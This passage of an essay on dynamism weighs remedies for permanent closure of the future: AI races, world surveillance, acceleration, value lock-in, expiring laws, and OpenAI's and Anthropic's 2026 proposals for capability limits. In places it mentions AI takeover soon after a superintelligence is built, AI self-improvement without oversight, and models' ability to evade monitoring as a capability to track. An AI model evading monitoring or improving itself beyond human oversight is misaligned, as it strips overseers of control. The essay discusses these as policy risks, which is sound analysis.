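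The reasoning works just as well with the countries swapped. A Chinese official who feared permanent American supremacy could use it to justify a Chinese lead, and each country's efforts would confirm the other's fears. Americans can reply that they can vote their government out, which is an important difference but a weaker safeguard if AI makes coups possible in established democracies.

A lead also delays a rival's lock-in without necessarily preventing it. If the Chinese government were two years behind, it could get the same tools for controlling its own people two years later. The lead would prevent that lock-in only if the leading country used the time to do something useful, such as build defences or negotiate a treaty. It could also use the time to stop its rival from ever catching up, but that would come close to the world dominance the argument was supposed to prevent. If MacAskill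 and Karnofsky are right that a few months could be decisive, two years would be more than enough time to do this.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an article in Current Affairs, makes a related objection to "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from their government's AI-enabled repression, and the article argues that this is a strange reason to build American weapons. It also calls his view of good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". The article is right that an American lead might do little for people in China, but Amodei could answer that he also wants to prevent a worldwide dictatorship.

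Racing might cause a different permanent disaster. Bostrom notes that a leading developer might have to either launch an AI before it is safe or lose its lead to a rival willing to take bigger risks. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes a similar warning that "unrestrained competition" could make the dangers worse. Anthropic agrees that a close race would discourage caution, and sees this as a reason to want a larger lead. A larger lead would make AI safer only if the leader slowed down.

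The people making the case often have something to gain. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Anthropic sells AI too, and controls that hold back Chinese developers would help it. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a good reason to get estimates of the danger from somebody else.

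Amodei does put limits on the remedy. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he mainly wants democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. According to The Decoder, he rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home but would let democracies use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". The limits at home show that he recognises the remedy's danger, but it is unclear how well they would hold during a crisis.

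### Minute chances of disaster

If ending all experimentation is bad enough, even a tiny chance of it may seem to justify banning an experiment. Suppose an open society runs a million experiments a year and can expect to stay open for a thousand years, so it has a billion experiments ahead of it. If they are all equally valuable, any single one is worth running only if its chance of ending the rest is below one in a billion. If the society could expect to stay open for ten million years, the limit would be one in ten trillion. Nobody can show that a new drug, crop or religion is that safe.

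How much it is worth spending to avoid a tiny risk of extinction depends largely on whether future generations count. In his Econlib post, Caplan values a life at $10 million, so a one-in-a-million risk to each of seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion, a large sum but one the world could afford. The philosopher Huemer (2020) includes future generations. If humanity could last a million years with a steady population of eight billion, about 100 trillion people would live in that time, and a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of 100 million lives. At Caplan's $10 million per life, avoiding that risk would be worth $1,000 trillion, several times what the whole world produces in a year. Huemer stresses that his numbers are guesses.

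A tiny probability of an enormous loss can outweigh any ordinary good, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger who claims to be a wizard promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Cremer and Kemp know of no practical and consistent solution, though they grant there are respectable arguments for accepting fanaticism.

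For a dynamist, the calculation also gives no reason to prefer the ban. A routine study of soil bacteria has a minute chance of starting a plague, but also a minute chance of finding the antibiotic that stops one, and nobody can tell which chance is larger. When the chances are this small, the same reasoning supports requiring the study as much as banning it.

One response is to treat any chance below some threshold as zero. If the threshold were one in a million, almost every ordinary experiment could go ahead. But a thousand activities a year, each just under the threshold, would together bring a risk of nearly 0.1% a year, which is the whole yearly risk in the toy model. The total risk would therefore need a limit too. People also can't reliably distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-hundred-million chance when the event has never happened.

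Cremer and Kemp suggest that a plausibility assessment could replace a numerical threshold. Such a test might require a description of how the disaster would happen and some evidence that it could. The fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere would have passed, since physicists could name the reaction and calculate whether it would spread. The test would rule out the general worry that any new thing might have unknown effects, but it would also lead people to ignore a real danger that nobody had managed to describe.

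The case for reducing AI risk doesn't depend on tiny probabilities if the researchers' median estimate of 5% is anywhere near right. Cremer and Kemp question whether surveys of researchers can establish the risk, and they call the story of how AI would cause extinction "far from complete". Even so, people have described several ways AI could end experimentation, and researchers can gather evidence about them from existing systems, so the risk from AI should pass a plausibility test.

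### Speeding up to find defences sooner

Tabarrok proposes that someone who fears black balls could also try to draw more balls, faster. He assumes that every dangerous technology has at least one antidote. Vaccines or better masks, for example, could protect people from an engineered virus without world surveillance. Nobody knows in advance which balls are dangerous and which are antidotes, but if he is right, society is safe as long as the antidote doesn't come too late.

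Tabarrok gives an extreme example with only two balls, a black one and its white antidote. If people refuse to draw, they stagnate until a natural disaster destroys them. If they draw, they are equally likely to go extinct or to gain a future that is safe for good. He concludes that drawing has the higher expected value if the safe future lasts long enough. If stagnation would last a million years and life is equally good in both futures, the safe one would need to last more than two million years. Reasoning from permanence can therefore favor taking a 50% risk of immediate extinction, which most people who worry about AI would surely reject.

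Tabarrok's case for wider research is that drawing several balls at once increases the chance that an antidote arrives no later than the danger. Suppose an urn holds 100 inventions, including one black ball and one antidote, and people draw k of them each year in random order. The two arrive in the same year with probability (k − 1)/99, and otherwise each is equally likely to come first. If arriving in the same year is good enough, drawing more balls helps. If the antidote needs a year's head start, drawing more balls makes things worse:

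| Inventions per year | Chance of safety if the antidote works at once | Chance of safety if it needs a year's head start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 55% | 45% |
| 50 | 75% | 25% |

The second assumption is often more realistic, because people have to make a defence and distribute it before it protects them. Moderna designed its covid vaccine within days in January 2020, but Americans outside trials couldn't get any covid vaccine until December. A weapon may need to work only once, in one place, while the defence has to work everywhere. But defenders have an advantage in numbers, because many more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one.

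Tabarrok also argues, more convincingly, that faster progress shortens the dangerous period between a black ball and its antidote. If the period lasts 50 years and brings a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, people have a 36% chance of getting through it. Doubling the speed of research cuts the period to 25 years and raises the chance to 60%. If distributing the antidote takes another 20 years however fast the research goes, the chances fall to 24% and 40%, so speed still helps. But speed does little against a disaster that immediately follows the discovery. If the first superintelligence takes over soon after somebody builds it, people will need the defence beforehand.

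Bostrom would slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, an approach he calls differential technological development. He says using lasers to enrich uranium is an obvious thing not to work on, because it could make bombs easier to build. Tabarrok uses the same technology to show how a ban can backfire, since companies that wanted fuel for power stations would obey it but North Korea would not. He is happy for researchers and donors to choose safer projects, and would rather have governments fund beneficial technologies than ban dangerous ones. He and Bostrom agree that the order of inventions matters, but disagree about whether governments can improve it.

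### Counting each remedy's own risk

The bare argument can't choose among these remedies, though they plainly conflict. A world government would forbid the race, and a ban on slight risks would stop the acceleration. Each remedy could also cause a closure of its own:

| Remedy | Closure it might prevent | Closure it might cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World surveillance | Extinction caused by a few people with a cheap weapon | A world tyranny that nobody can overthrow |
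| A race for dominance | A rival's permanent rule | AI takeover through haste, or the winner's permanent rule |
| A ban on slight risks | Any disaster that an invention could start | Permanent stagnation |
| Maximum acceleration | A disaster during a long wait for defences | A disaster that arrives before people can deploy a defence |

The obvious way to fix the argument is to compare the total chance of permanent closure with and without the remedy, counting closure caused by the remedy itself. The sixth premise then becomes the claim that some measures lower this total, even though they may carry risks of their own.

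Suppose a policy cuts the chance of extinction from 5% to 2%, but adds some chance of a permanent tyranny. If e is the remaining chance of extinction and t is the added chance of tyranny, and the two are independent, the total is

1 − (1 − e)(1 − t)

If the policy adds a 4% risk of tyranny, the total risk rises from 5% to about 6%, and a dynamist should oppose it even if it prevents no experiments. If it adds 1%, the total falls to about 3%. The total stays at 5% if the policy adds about 3.1%. Below that, a dynamist would still have to decide whether the lower risk was worth the experiments the policy prevented.

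The repair doesn't automatically rule out world government. Caplan put the risk of lasting world totalitarianism over the next thousand years at 25% if the world became one country, and 0.1% if the number of countries didn't fall. On his figures, a world government that removed all risk of extinction would lower the combined risk of extinction and totalitarianism only if the extinction risk was otherwise above about 25% over the thousand years. A brief period of danger with a 5% risk of extinction would be well below that threshold. But if the toy model's 0.1% yearly risk came entirely from extinction and lasted the full thousand years, the combined risk would be about 63% without a world government and about 55% with one that only halved the yearly risk.

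So a dynamist who rejects world government even then must either doubt these figures or care about something besides keeping the future open, and both are reasonable. Caplan called his own numbers guesswork, and the assumption that the danger stays constant for a thousand years is only a convenient one.

### Who would make the estimates

Nobody has seen a permanent world tyranny, so nobody can check an estimate of how likely a policy is to cause one. Cremer and Kemp warn that numbers can make personal guesses and moral preferences look objective when they aren't. A government that wants more power will tend to underestimate the risk of abusing it, and an AI company may underestimate the risks of its own products. Cremer and Kemp point out that the armed forces, technology companies and powerful states that run surveillance often create the most dangerous technologies.

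They want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on policies meant to reduce such risks, since those citizens would live with the results. They believe that diverse groups make better judgements than small groups of experts, and that voters are unlikely to accept a plan that might kill many of them. Citizens have no more experience of permanent tyranny than experts do, so an assembly might not produce a better number, but its members would be less likely to gain from the policy.

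The result also depends on how people combine the estimates. Suppose three equally credible experts put the added risk of tyranny at 1%, 3% and 8%. With the middle estimate, the policy in the example just passes, because the total risk is 4.9% with the policy and 5% without it. With the average, which is 4%, it fails. A decision based on these probabilities should use the average, because it gives proper weight to the expert who put the risk at 8%.

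Some measures are justified even when the risk estimates are poor. If independent audits cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.5% and add an estimated 0.01% risk of permanent tyranny, they lower the total risk even if the true added risk is ten times as high. The margin for error is much smaller for the larger policy in the example. Someone who thinks it adds a 1% risk of tyranny, when the true figure is 4%, will support a policy that makes permanent closure more likely. Justifying large new powers therefore requires far better evidence than justifying audits.

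The safest measures tend to give nobody much lasting power over others. Bostrom's list of more limited steps includes watching for disease outbreaks, improving air filters, protecting whistleblowers, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. Tabarrok thinks moderate international policing of the most dangerous technologies could also bring some easy gains, so the two agree on more than their papers suggest. But Bostrom warns that limited steps protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while. A dynamist who supports only these steps has to accept the remaining risk.

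## Whether keeping the future open requires fixing some things in place

A small risk of permanent closure adds up if it persists. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. At the toy model's 0.1% a year, it has about a 37% chance of still being open after a thousand years and practically none after a million.

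For an open society to have any chance of lasting forever, the yearly chance of closure has to keep falling, and fall fast enough that all the yearly chances add up to a finite total. The table starts each case at 0.1%:

| Yearly chance of closure | Still open after 1,000 years | Still open after a million years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 0.1% | 37% | Practically zero |
| Falls slowly (to half after 100 years, a tenth after 900, and so on) | 79% | 40% |
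| Halves every century | 82% | 82% |

If the chance of closure falls slowly, a society can stay open for a very long time, but it still closes in the end. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman infer that if closure ever becomes permanently very unlikely, at least some stabilisation must already have happened. This needn't involve an institution, since defence might turn out to be so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer a neighbour. But nobody can count on that, so people who want an open future may have to fix something in place on purpose. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention that even a libertarian group might want very long-lasting constraints against interfering with people's freedom.

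### The lock-in paradox and the long reflection

MacAskill writes, in a passage that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that people need to lock in "some institutions and ideas" to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He calls this the lock-in paradox in *What We Owe the Future*.

His ideal is a "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and can debate what a good life is. It might last many centuries, and until it ended nobody would do anything irreversible, such as locking in values or settling other star systems. In the meantime he would encourage political experiments and protect free speech. He also suggests norms or laws to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market.

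On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether a long reflection might be dangerous. If moral progress is a random walk and people today have been lucky, another thousand years of it could undo their gains. MacAskill replied that moral progress isn't generally random, because good moral arguments have some influence on what people believe, though he thinks this is "a weak force, unfortunately". That admission is awkward because a weak force can decide the outcome only if somebody holds back stronger ones, such as war and population growth, for centuries.

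*On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Schliesser, 2023) quotes another of MacAskill's reasons for ruling out lock-in. If everyone could see that nobody was going to lock in their values, nobody would need to rush to do it first. This would remove one of the main arguments for racing to dominate the world, provided rivals believed the assurance.

Schliesser objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. He also thinks that wanting a plurality of values is different from accepting deep moral disagreement, which means tolerating closed-minded people who don't want to explore. Dynamists face the same difficulty, since an open society will always include some people who don't want it to be open.

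### Popper and the German constitution

The philosopher Karl Popper described the "paradox of tolerance" in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that if a society tolerates everyone without limit, the intolerant may destroy it, and tolerance with it. Popper didn't want to silence the intolerant as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check. But he claimed a right to use force against those who refuse to argue and teach their followers to answer arguments with fists or pistols.

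Germany put a similar idea into law after the Nazis had used a democratic constitution to end democracy. In March 1933, with the Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding, the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by the required two-thirds majority, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The Basic Law of 1949 therefore forbids any amendment that affects certain principles, including human dignity and democracy. The clause doesn't list itself among the things it protects, so somebody might try to repeal it first and the principles afterwards. German lawyers generally read it as protecting itself too.

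Even so, the Basic Law will lapse under its last article if the German people freely adopt a new constitution, though lawyers disagree about whether the new one could drop the protected principles. Their protection also depends on judges, officials and soldiers respecting it. An AGI built to enforce a constitution would remove that weakness, but it would also make a badly chosen clause much harder to escape.

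In March 1861 the US Congress approved such a clause, an amendment that would have barred any later amendment from letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. The Civil War halted ratification after only a few states had approved it, and in 1865 Americans amended the constitution to abolish slavery. Much the same legal device can protect democracy or slave owners, so anyone who wants to make something permanent needs a good way to decide what.

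### Hanson's objection to central powers

Hanson thinks any power strong enough to run a long reflection, or to limit competition between countries, could itself cause lock-in. He accepts that unrestrained competition may make values converge in the long run, but guesses that this would happen much faster under central regulators. He also suspects that many people like regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear those values would lose a fair contest. He exempts MacAskill from this suspicion, and grants that more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt.

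A guardian of the reflection could itself fall into the hands of someone who makes their own rule permanent. If the chance of this were 0.1% each year, a reflection lasting 500 years would have about a 39% chance of ending that way. Getting this below 5% would require a yearly chance of about 0.01%. No world government has ever existed, so there is no track record for judging whether one could be that safe.

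MacAskill has the opposite worry, that if nobody restrained competition, the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would eventually suppress all the others. They needn't be the best ones, because a society can grow richer or have more children than its neighbours without being morally better. He therefore prefers that people change their values through reason, reflection and empathy.

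History gives both of them some support. When the Portuguese king turned down Columbus's plan to sail west, Columbus could take it to Spain, which he couldn't have done in a united Europe. Competition among European states kept many such options open. It also helped produce the empires that destroyed much of what Columbus found in the Americas.

Hanson complained in 2022 that MacAskill didn't consider the risk from the regulations he favoured, but MacAskill's later work does consider such risks. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he sees a strong risk that having a single country or project lead the development of AGI would produce one extremely powerful entity. He prefers versions of this approach that divide power, for example among several companies in the leading country or among democratic allies. He also wants to stop any one country from dominating the world after AGI,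 since even a democracy could become autocratic once it no longer needs people's work. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, his examples of value lock-in include setting up a world government.

Dividing power weakens Hanson's objection but doesn't remove it. Several guardians are harder to capture than one, but they can still agree to share permanent control, especially if their citizens can no longer remove them.

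### Fixing procedures instead of outcomes

Giving the guardians of an open future less to protect is one way to make them less dangerous. Lizka (2025), in *Notes on dynamism, power, & virtue*, hopes for minimal boundaries "that enable stability without freezing the future", and expects that any specific long-term institution people designed now "will be trash". MacAskill's view, endorsed in a Prospect article, is that people should protect broad dispositions, such as openness to moral argument, and not stake everything on particular views about politics, sex or religion. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly suggest that institutions could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection.

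These proposals would fix the procedures for making changes but leave the outcomes open. The distinction is useful but less clear in practice.

Free speech is one of the clearest examples of a procedure. It leaves people to reach their own conclusions and lets them argue against any rule, including the one that protects free speech. But somebody has to decide what it covers, and MacAskill asks only for "certain forms" of it. A clause written today might protect a company that sends ten million persuasive AI agents into a public debate, while a clause that excluded AI agents might let a government silence its critics by calling them bots.

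A right to leave protects people whose community has made a mistake, and it keeps rival communities available for comparison. But it can conflict with other safeguards. MacAskill wants to delay the settlement of space, partly because a country or company that grabbed resources there first might come to dominate everyone else. He suggests that new laws could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, which would mean that a group wanting to leave Earth's civilisation altogether would need permission from the people it wanted to leave.

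Children further complicate the right to leave a community. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Amish parents could take their children out of school after the eighth grade. An Amish adult is legally free to leave, but leaving is likely to be harder without a high school education. A right to leave that addressed this would have to include some rules about how parents bring up their children, and those rules would favour some ways of life over others.

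Procedures such as free elections depend on a ban on creating unshakeably loyal citizens, even though the ban looks like a rule about outcomes because it forbids one kind of person. Suppose a party has the support of 40% of ten million voters. If it creates just over two million citizens, human or artificial, who can vote and will always support it, it can win every election from then on. This could happen even if every vote were free and honestly counted. The new citizens could also have free speech and a right to leave, but they would never want to use either against the party.

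The ban would be hard to define, because parents deliberately pass on their faith and many people want AI systems that nobody can persuade to help with a coup. It could be limited to minds designed to obey a particular person or party no matter what those minds learn. That would allow AI systems that firmly refuse unlawful orders, but it would also allow a population designed never to doubt a creed, so it is probably too narrow. Still, the ban may be the best of the three candidates for a permanent rule, because by the time people discovered they needed it, they might already be outvoted.

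Procedures also aren't neutral. In an essay that Lizka excerpts, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a liberal approach in which people leave one another alone within agreed boundaries. He concedes that drawing the boundaries takes a moral stand and probably requires some specifically human values. It might be better to test a rule by whether people living under it could discover that it was a mistake and change it, even if slowly, than by whether it is purely procedural. The 1861 amendment fails this test because it would have closed the legal route to abolition no matter how many people came to want it.

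### Commitments that expire

MacAskill would avoid making many decisions permanent. In *How to Make the Future Better*, he proposes that any major new law or institution should end after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people reauthorise it. The period could also be measured in computation, which would make sense if AI packed a century of change into a few years. He thinks this would work best for questions where nobody yet knows the right answer, such as what rights to give AI systems and how to use resources in space.

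He cites Intelsat, an international project that built the first global communications satellite network, as a successful example. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade other countries to join the United States.

MacAskill also quotes Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Jefferson had calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive when a law was passed would be dead 19 years later. If medicine ended ageing, the same generation could go on living under laws it had chosen, and this argument for expiry would lose most of its force. Madison thought a government revised so often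 would lose the respect that comes with age.

Time limits on powers fail when the people who hold the powers can renew them. The Enabling Act was due to expire in 1937, but by then the Reichstag contained only Hitler's supporters, who renewed it that year and again in 1939. Hitler extended it himself in 1943. By contrast, the FBI used the Patriot Act's surveillance powers, but only Congress could renew them, and it eventually let some lapse.

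If an independent body has an even chance of refusing to renew a power every 20 years, the power lasts 40 years on average. If the holders influence the decision enough to cut the chance of refusal to 1%, the average rises to 2,000 years. The holders also know from the expiry date how long they have to gain that influence. The leaders MacAskill describes, who use each term to secure a longer one, could start from a 20-year law passed in good faith.

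Letting protections expire creates the opposite problem. Suppose a ban on designing loyal voters comes up for renewal every 20 years and has a 1% chance of failing each time. It would have only about a 60% chance of surviving a thousand years, and one failure might be enough to cause lock-in. So it makes sense to put expiry dates on grants of power and to be much more reluctant to put them on limits to power. Some laws both grant and limit power. A treaty that bans a dangerous kind of AI also empowers its inspectors, and countries might want the inspectors' powers to expire while the ban remains.

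### A proposal for evolving limits

In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, would fix the procedure for changing the limits but not the limits themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and moving past each threshold should require proof of adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

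They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) makes the case for this measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options.

The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right if each company judges its own safeguards, because it would then be giving itself permission to continue. If an outside body judged them and no evidence ever satisfied it, the limit would become a permanent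 ban. Altman and Brockman seem willing to accept such a ban in principle, but they don't explain how to tell a justified refusal from an endless one.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, another way of expressing perplexity. He also says that people must prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. But he thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit, because it measures only the first stage of training and misses the second, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

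Kaplan's examples appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Kaplan also thinks developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on the first stage of training would also encourage them to put more effort into the second, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour.

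A limit on perplexity might still slow AI down. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best ones did, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov calls it "far from given" that this result holds for the leading companies' private models, but if it does, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Safety researchers might greatly value the extra time.

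The exchange shows how a procedure can favour certain outcomes before anyone sets a limit. If companies agreed to cap perplexity, they would in effect agree to do more reinforcement learning. They would therefore need a way to change the measure as well as the limit. Kaplan also wants to track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

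*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. These steps are more definite than OpenAI's principles, but Anthropic imposed them on itself and could drop them.

### A good world that has stopped changing

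In *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein reads MacAskill's case for openness as a response to ignorance. People today don't know what future people will value, and future people will probably have greater insight. On this view, openness is mainly a way to find something better, so its value should shrink as people learn. A society that had debated for ten thousand years and could no longer find anything wrong with its way of life would have much less reason to keep risking it by staying open to change.

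A rough calculation shows when it might make sense to stop debating and make a way of life permanent. Suppose people believe they have found a good one. Making it permanent would be worth 80 points if they are right and only 20 if they are wrong. They could instead debate for another century, find out for certain, and correct any mistake, so that the result would be worth 80 either way. But the toy model's 0.1% yearly risk of a permanent disaster worth nothing reduces the expected value of waiting to about 72 points. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance that they are wrong is above about 13%.

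Most societies have probably been surer than that and still been wrong. An eighteenth-century parliament of slave owners might have put its chance of a serious moral mistake at 1%. People who use this reasoning should therefore discount their own confidence heavily. But if they discount it without limit, they will never stop, however good their world becomes.

It also matters which kinds of change have stopped. People in a world with settled values could still write songs and fall in love, and they might still invent things. If they could reconsider those values but saw no reason to, a dynamist would have little to object to. If they had found a good way of life and then made it impossible to reconsider, their lives might be just as pleasant, but nobody could correct a mistake discovered later.

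Some people would consider that a loss even if no mistake ever came to light. At 20, John Stuart Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for came about at once, and realised he would not. He later argued in *On Liberty* that choosing one's own way of life is part of living well, so a good life that somebody else had picked would lack something. His reaction at 20 is weak evidence, since he was depressed at the time. But many people do seem to want to help improve the world as well as enjoy the benefits.

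The wish to keep the future open has to be weighed against how badly an open world could go. It could end in permanent tyranny, or with billions of people living in misery, and the victims would get little comfort from knowing that their ancestors had kept their options open. Someone who values openness for its own sake has to say how much of that risk they would accept to preserve it. Postrel's examples of air bags and breast implants don't help much with this, because in both cases she thought central control had produced a bad result. They support openness as a way of correcting mistakes, but they don't show how much she would give up for it in a world with no mistakes left to correct.
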